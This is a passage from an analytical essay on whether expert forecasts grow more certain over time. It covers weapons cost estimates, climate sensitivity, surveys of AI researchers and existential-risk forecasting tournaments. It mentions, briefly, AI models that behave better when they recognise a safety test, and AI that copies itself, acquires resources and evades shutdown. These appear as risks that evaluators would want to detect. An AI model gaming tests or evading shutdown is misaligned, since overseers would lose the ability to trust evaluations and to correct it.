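The industry's learning also stayed within individual projects. Merrow and colleagues saw no improvement in cost estimates over the roughly 12 years their data covered. Many companies kept poor records or never analysed them, and people treated each failure as a one-off. In some cases managers sent an estimate back as "too high", and the estimators cut the allowance for surprises. The revised estimates were usually further from the final cost than the originals. Merrow and colleagues left these cases out of the cost analysis, so the industry's full record was worse than the table suggests.

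### Weapons programmes

American weapons programmes have to pass formal approvals, so the error left in their cost estimates can be measured at each one. Mark Arena and colleagues did this for completed programmes in RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* (2006). Final costs averaged 46% more than the estimate at Milestone B, the approval for development, according to a summary reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007). Measured from the later approval for production, average growth was 16%.

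Some of that fall is arithmetic, because the money spent on development is already known by the second approval. Suppose a programme has an estimate of $100 million at Milestone B and a final cost of $146 million. At the production approval its estimate would be about $126 million. If it has already spent $30 million by then, the estimate for the rest is $96 million and the true figure is $116 million, a 21% overrun. That is still less than half the original error, so the estimators did learn something during development. But even when officials can inspect working prototypes, the estimate of the remaining cost is typically much too low.

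Programmes approved in later decades did no better on average. Younossi, Arena and colleagues found in *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007) that growth in development costs had stayed high for three decades. McNicol, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, looked at unit costs in 151 programmes approved between 1970 and 2007 and found no substantial or consistent effect from changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons.

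A newer study, *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023), appears to have found a narrowing. It divides each programme's latest reported cost by its estimate at Milestone B. Neither the typical overrun nor delays changed significantly between decades, but the standard deviation of the cost ratio fell in every decade.

| Decade of approval | Programmes | Median ratio of latest cost to estimate | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, completed programmes only |
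|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 29 | 1.44 | 3.62 | 3.69 |
| 1980s | 45 | 0.98 | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| 1990s | 37 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 2000s | 42 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 2010s | 29 | 1.02 | 0.37 | too few |

Jones and colleagues suggest that estimators have become more consistent and that the remaining overruns come from keeping early figures low to make budgets look acceptable. If so, planners could correct for much of the error by adding a standard percentage.

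There are good reasons to doubt the apparent gain in forecasting. Of the 29 programmes from the 2010s, 27 were still running, so they had had less time to go wrong. Looking only at completed programmes does not fully fix this, because the 2000s programmes that had already finished may be those that went smoothly. The 2000s programmes still running had a standard deviation of 0.84, nearly twice that of the finished ones. Total cost also depends on how many units the military buys. When Jones and colleagues compared cost per unit among completed programmes, the standard deviations no longer differed significantly between decades. Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect steadier purchasing.

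### Climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Decades of satellites, field measurements and much faster computers followed, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range.

The range narrowed briefly in between, when the IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007. The IPCC put it back to 1.5°C in 2013 because studies of recent warming gave lower values than climate models did, and because of this disagreement the 2013 report gave no best estimate. The meaning of the range had also changed. Charney's panel had called it a "probable error", whereas the later IPCC reports gave it at least a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. Scientists may therefore have learned more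 than the unchanged numbers suggest.

High values were particularly hard to rule out. In a simple model, sensitivity is S = F/λ, where F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is how much more heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.3, S is about 3.1°C. If λ could be 0.4 higher or lower, S could be as low as 2.4°C or as high as 4.4°C. A symmetrical error in λ therefore extends the range of S almost twice as far above the central estimate as below it.

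The range finally narrowed when scientists combined different kinds of evidence. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, used the physics of individual processes, such as how clouds respond to warming, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and evidence of ancient climates. They found values below 2°C hard to reconcile with any of the three, while the amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. Their main calculation gave a two-thirds chance of a sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Allowing for doubts about their assumptions widened this to 2.3 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC drew on this work and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as Charney's.

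Combining lines of evidence works so well because the effects of independent lines multiply. Suppose a scientist gives high climate sensitivity a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees three lines of evidence that each halve the odds. If the lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 32, or about 3%. If all three rely on the same assumption about clouds, they may count for little more than one, and the odds fall only to about 1 to 8, or 11%. Other sources of error are not shared. For example, smoke and dust from industry make the modern temperature record hard to interpret but don't affect measurements of ice-age cooling.

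Climate models, by contrast, came to disagree more. The generation of models that fed into the 2021 report had sensitivities of 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C for the previous generation. Anyone who measured uncertainty by this spread would have concluded that it was growing, while the assessment that weighed the models against other evidence was narrowing its range.

The narrower range may still be wrong. Nobody can check it against an outcome, as RAND could check estimates against finished plants, because the full warming takes centuries or more. The range also depends heavily on judgement, since few scientists understand all the lines of evidence. Charney's panel relied partly on an early model by James Hansen. In 2023, he and his colleagues argued for a climate sensitivity of about 4.8°C, well above the IPCC's likely range.

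### Negative learning

In a 2008 paper, Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster studied negative learning, in which research moves beliefs away from the truth. One of their examples was the ozone layer. In 1979 scientists expected the chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators to eventually destroy more than 15% of the world's ozone. By the early 1980s, better laboratory measurements of the relevant reactions had lowered that forecast to around 3%. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by about a third.

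The models lacked reactions that take place on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar stratosphere, so better laboratory measurements of other reactions made the forecasts more precise without bringing them closer to what was happening over Antarctica. Oppenheimer and colleagues showed with a formal model that a planner who updates beliefs correctly can make the same mistake and choose costly policies as a result. Negative learning is more dangerous than disconcerting learning, because disconcerting learning makes experts less certain and so gives them a reason to be careful.

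### When ranges narrow

Ranges are more likely to narrow when the thing being estimated doesn't change. Climate sensitivity is a property of the planet, and a company settles the design of a process plant well before finishing it. Weapons programmes can change drastically. The US Navy first planned to buy 14 DDG 51 destroyers and ended up planning for 95, while a programme for 519 C-130 aircraft shrank to nine, so no cost estimator could have been right about either. AGI is more like the weapons programmes, because people keep revising what they mean by it.

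Repeated feedback improves forecasts only if it reaches the people making the next one. Process companies got a clear result from every plant they built but mostly failed to use it. AI forecasters get fast feedback on test scores, but so far none on whether people could control a far more capable system. Climate scientists also lack direct feedback on long-run warming, but they made progress by finding independent evidence.

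AI researchers can take that route too, but adding more tests of the same kind is not enough. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, 20 safety tests it can recognise all share the same flaw. A developer who counts them as 20 separate pieces of evidence at a decision gate could become very confident that a dangerous system is safe.

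## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI researchers see new results before almost anyone else, so if forecasts become more certain as the technology approaches, theirs should show it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked them nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues from October 2025, covers the first three surveys. In an *FAQ* that same month, AI Impacts promised the 2024 results "soon", but as of May 2026 it had posted nothing newer on its blog. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this finding cannot extend the series of forecasts because it is about policy opinions.

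### From individual answers to one curve

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six venues, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses (15%).

The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of being feasible. The other half estimate the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

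Either way, each person supplies three points. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to these points. This gives F_i(t), the probability that respondent i puts on HLMI within t years. The combined forecast is the average of all n curves,

F(t) = (1/n) Σ F_i(t),

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The combined curve reflects both each respondent's own uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents, so it would look very uncertain even if half of them were sure of 2030 and the other half were sure of 2100. The method of averaging also affects the curve's width. If three people give 1%, 5% and 90% chances of HLMI by some date, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that taking medians always produces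 a narrower curve. Adamczewski preferred medians, but had very low confidence that they were an improvement.

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers. The worst fits miss the 10% or 90% answer, which determine the respondent's spread. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Even so, the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly.

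### The dates moved closer, and the range shrank in step

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The 50% date for full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, moved from 2164 to 2116. The table also gives the years in which the combined curves cross 10%. The ratio is the number of years from the survey to the 50% date, divided by the number of years from the survey to the 10% date.

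| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years between the two | 36 | 31 | 20 |
| Ratio of the two waits | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years between the two | 102 | 114 | 79 |
| Ratio of the two waits | 6.1 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

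For HLMI, the lower half of the range narrowed from 36 years to 20, but proportionally it did not narrow and may have widened slightly. (The ratios are imprecise because the figures are rounded to whole years. The 2023 ratio of 6.0 could be anything from about 5.2 to 7.) The wait until the 50% date shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. Shrinking the 36-year gap by the same factor would give 19 years, close to the observed 20. The researchers expected HLMI sooner, but they were no more certain of the date relative to how far away it was. The range for full automation first widened in years and then narrowed, again with no lasting change in proportion.

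The upper half of the range is harder to track because Grace and colleagues do not give the years in which the combined curves reach 90%. For the 2023 survey, Adamczewski gives the years in which they reach 20% and 80%. These are 2031 and 2110 for HLMI, and 2051 and 2843 for full automation. The later HLMI date is about 11 times as far from 2023 as the earlier one. For the years around 2080 and 2100, the individual curves for full automation cluster near either zero or 100%.

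*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) allows a rough comparison over a longer period. It surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the 2023 AI Impacts respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, the median answers for 50% and 90% were 20 and 50 years, or 2043 and 2073. The median dates barely moved over a decade that included most of the progress in modern AI. The wait until the 50% date fell by about a third, while the gap between the 50% and 90% dates stayed at roughly 30 years. The two surveys used different respondents, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that this gap narrowed.

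### How far apart the researchers are

The clearest evidence on individual researchers comes from the raw 2023 answers, before curve-fitting. Among respondents who named years, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, so a typical respondent's 80% interval was about 45 years wide. Respondents disagreed with each other about as widely, with the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance running from 7 to 50 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for HLMI within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%.

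The researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

The published results don't show whether this scatter grew or shrank. For 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts plotted samples of individual curves without measuring how far apart they were. The band around the combined forecast is visibly thinner in 2023, but it is a confidence interval for the average opinion. Its width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents, so going from 461 to 1,714 answers would roughly halve it even if nobody's opinion changed. Grace and colleagues warn readers not to take the thinner band for convergence. According to Adamczewski, a band that held 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

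### The same event, decades apart

In 2023, the 50% date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation too. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Although it was smaller in 2023 than in 2016, it had grown relative to the expected wait for HLMI. The wait for full automation was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 and 3.9 times as long in 2023. The combined forecasts also predicted that machines would surpass surgeons and AI researchers only after HLMI, which by definition includes the work of both.

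The order of the questions may be part of the cause. Before the question on full automation, respondents consider four specific jobs and think of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. The wording also differs, since only the HLMI question asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption. These differences seem too small to explain a 69-year gap. Most readers never learn of the gap, because people rarely quote the later date. Of seven academic articles that Adamczewski found citing either result, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

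A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. In 2023, people asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have held the same opinions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same effect in 2016 and 2022. Some of the apparent disagreement between researchers therefore comes from how the questions are worded. Adamczewski mentions the possibility that expert opinion on the matter is "undefined or unstable", in which case there is no single distribution for a better survey to find.

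Comparisons between surveys can still be valid despite these problems, because each survey gave each wording to about half its respondents, and a constant bias cancels out when one survey's result is subtracted from another's. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Comparing an HLMI date from one year with a full-automation date from another would be worthless.

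### Changing respondents and missing ones

Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 seem to have had similar views to the rest. The 50% dates of people who had published at the two original conferences differed from those of the others by about three months for HLMI and six years for full automation, which is small next to the shifts of 13 and 48 years. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who named years. After dropping extreme answers, they found that the average wait fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for full automation (13 to 62).

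The shift from 2022 to 2023 is therefore real, at least among the kind of people who answer these surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and respondents may have learned from it, overreacted to it, or both. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Across 32 tasks, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 tasks it moved later. Comparisons with 2016 are less reliable, since only 259 people answered the HLMI question that year and only 97 answered the one on full automation.

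Most of the people AI Impacts contacts never respond, and their opinions could differ from those of respondents. To limit this bias, the group described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. It also looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Seniority had little effect on opinions about risk. People in Asia also responded less often, and respondents who had studied there expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample might give a somewhat earlier date. These checks cover only traits that are public. Non-response would distort a trend only if its effect changed between surveys, and the response rates of 17% and 15%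 give no particular reason to suspect that.

None of these checks tests whether the forecasts are accurate. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and HLMI was not achieved by then. A calibrated forecaster would expect that result nine times out of ten, but a single outcome is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Estimates of extinction risk

In every survey, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% each time, even though the expected date of HLMI moved by 13 years. In 2022 the group added direct questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table combines these results with the means from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

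| Question | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar | not asked | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Failure to control AI causes it | not asked | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

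The median stayed constant, but other measures changed. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If slightly more respondents had given at least 10% in 2022, the median would have doubled. Yet a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the risk at 0%.

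The apparent fall in researchers' concern in 2023 is doubtful. Only 559 of the 738 people who took part in 2022 answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. In 2022, 48% of those who answered, or about 268 people, gave a probability of at least 10%. If everyone who dropped out before answering would have given less than 10%, the true share was 268 out of 738, or 36%, and there was no fall. That is an extreme assumption, but a milder version could account for part of the change. AI Impacts argues convincingly in its FAQ that dropping out cannot have distorted the 2023 medians, because 95% of respondents finished the survey, but that argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

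Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Extinction from a failure to control AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because it is one form of it, but respondents gave it a higher median in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts could reasonably suggest chance as an explanation in 2022, when each question had about 150 answers. Chance is less likely in 2023, when the questions had 1,321 and 661 answers. The mean for the general extinction question is also nearly twice the mean for an extremely bad outcome, although the latter question assumes that HLMI exists, which ought to make extinction from AI more likely.

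Many individual researchers are very unsure about the outcome. In 2023, 64% of those surveyed gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

Comparisons of risk estimates between different groups are much less reliable than comparisons between surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers, but the audience had chosen to attend, and the question's wording and date were also different. Among AI researchers, those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or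 a similar outcome, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more. In the first case, average estimates could rise as more researchers take up the subject, even without new evidence about AI.

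## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its follow-up studies

AI Impacts surveyed researchers separately, so nobody had to defend a forecast to someone who disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people to forecast, explain their reasons and persuade each other over four months. If people disagree about AI risk because they answer in haste or have never heard the other side, the tournament should have brought them closer together.

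### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in a summary written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on world events up to two years ahead. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which must be a slip, because it also reports 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.

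Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons with teammates. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. It could not reward accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so for these it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which people earn more the better they predict the other participants' forecasts.

The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI reducing the population to below 5,000. About 30 of the experts counted as AI experts.

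| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants held these forecasts after months of debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

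The gap between the groups is widest for 2100 in percentage points but widest for 2030 in proportion, with the experts' figure for catastrophe by 2030 at 35 times the superforecasters'. The smallest probabilities deserve little trust, however. In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people were asked for odds ("1 in ...") rather than percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

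The groups differed little on whether AGI would arrive this century. Hadshar's summary of the timing forecasts gives the median chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared AGI to exist by 2100 as 75% among superforecasters and 87% among AI experts, though only five AI experts answered. If all extinction risk from AI came from AGI, dividing each group's forecast of that risk by its AGI forecast would give the risk once AGI exists, roughly 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.4% for experts. The experts' estimate would still be about seven times as high as the superforecasters', compared with eight times before the adjustment.

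After the tournament, the institute asked more directly, telling participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Learning that AGI was coming would therefore make both groups more worried and widen the gap between their medians from about 2 percentage points to 5, although the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' would fall from about nine to six.

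### Which group has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. It reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

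Individual participants, though, were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

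On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems then achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
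| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters' date and five years earlier than the experts'.

The experts' record on AI was better than the superforecasters', but how much better depends on how closely the four results are related. They are far from independent, because faster progress in language models makes all of them more likely. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, since multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters.

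The experts also did worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have looked perceptive about AI but been too optimistic about hydrogen.

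### Why a track record does not settle the dispute

The institute checked whether participants who were more accurate about 2025 gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accuracy about 2025 gave no clear reason to favour either high or low estimates for 2100.

Forecasting skill may still matter for judging long-run risk, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, and noise in the measurement pulls any correlation towards zero. But the overall scores don't support dismissing the worried participants as bad forecasters, or the unworried ones as people who failed to see AI coming.

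Using only the AI questions would favour the experts, but they were more accurate about the speed of AI progress, and the two groups already agreed that AGI would probably arrive by 2100. They mainly disagree about what happens afterwards. The institute also compared the participants most and least concerned about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators. Where those participants made the same near-term predictions, the results can't show who is right about the longer-term questions.

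More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1. Either result will mostly be evidence about when AGI arrives.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is even less useful. The experts' forecasts imply a 99.65% chance of reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply a 99.99% chance. An observer who initially thought each group equally likely to be right should move to 50.1% for the superforecasters if 2030 passes safely, and to only 53% if the whole century does. A catastrophe would favour the experts by nearly six to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. Karger, Atanasov and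 Tetlock (2022) had warned before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that the subject suffers from "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Some readers thought the tournament gave participants too little chance to persuade one another. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes him and suggests that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before. Other participants recalled waiting more than a week for a teammate's reply.

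The institute's next study dealt with these complaints. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people to discuss only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts whose tournament forecasts had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

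Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

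The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it is hard to say that the group moved in either direction.

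The two groups probably did not disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both for the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require many things to go wrong. They also knew that the concerned participants thought nobody could yet make advanced AI reliably share human aims, and that competition would make developers careless.

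### What each side wanted to know by 2030

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, events that would change someone's estimate of the risk depending on whether they happened by 2030. They turned the best into questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high existential risk would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the implied estimate of risk if it did not.

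Rosenberg and colleagues then scored the questions by how much uncertainty an answer would remove on average. Let p be someone's estimate of the risk, c the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ the estimates if it does and doesn't happen. The share of uncertainty removed is

[H(p) − cH(p₁) − (1 − c)H(p₀)] / H(p),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Like p(1 − p), H is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. A perfect crystal ball would score 100%.

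A question can score low even if its answer could change someone's estimate a lot. Suppose someone's estimate is 25%, and they see a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to about 6%. If the event did not happen, their estimate would rise to about 30%. A question about that event would score only about 5%. The highest score for any question on the list was 5.3% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

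The table shows six of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Their risk estimate if it happens / if not | Chance, sceptics | Their risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
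| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
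| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is partly reasonable, since trusted people who change their minds may have seen something important. But it also means neither group could name a specific event from which it would learn more than from the opinion of its own authorities. The sceptics would ignore a change of mind among AI safety researchers.

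The two groups' other favourite questions barely overlapped. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would swing an election or seek power in a way that made its developers shut it down. The concerned group wanted to know about war and about progress on making AI safe. Several popular topics, including economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models, had no value to the median person on either side. The dispute could also remain almost unchanged even if AI exceeded everyone's expectations in mathematics.

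The question expected to bring the two sides closest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. A negative finding would slightly reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

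The sceptics' low starting estimates limit how much any question can be expected to change their forecasts. Carlsmith's argument about future probabilities implies that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Ten unrelated questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of the original gap, but real questions about AI overlap heavily, and nobody asked participants how they would respond to combinations of answers.

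The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute is about how soon the danger follows the capability, and events before 2030 provide little evidence about that.

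### METR's pilot survey

METR and the institute asked a narrower question in a pilot survey published in August 2025. They asked eight experts with experience of AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in *effective compute* as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used for a model with the efficiency of its algorithms, so doubling the computing power and halving the amount the algorithms need would count as a fourfold increase.

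The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Evaluation results can therefore, in principle, reduce disagreement if the test is hard enough. Either group would have learned little from a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, since many of them already expected one by 2027.

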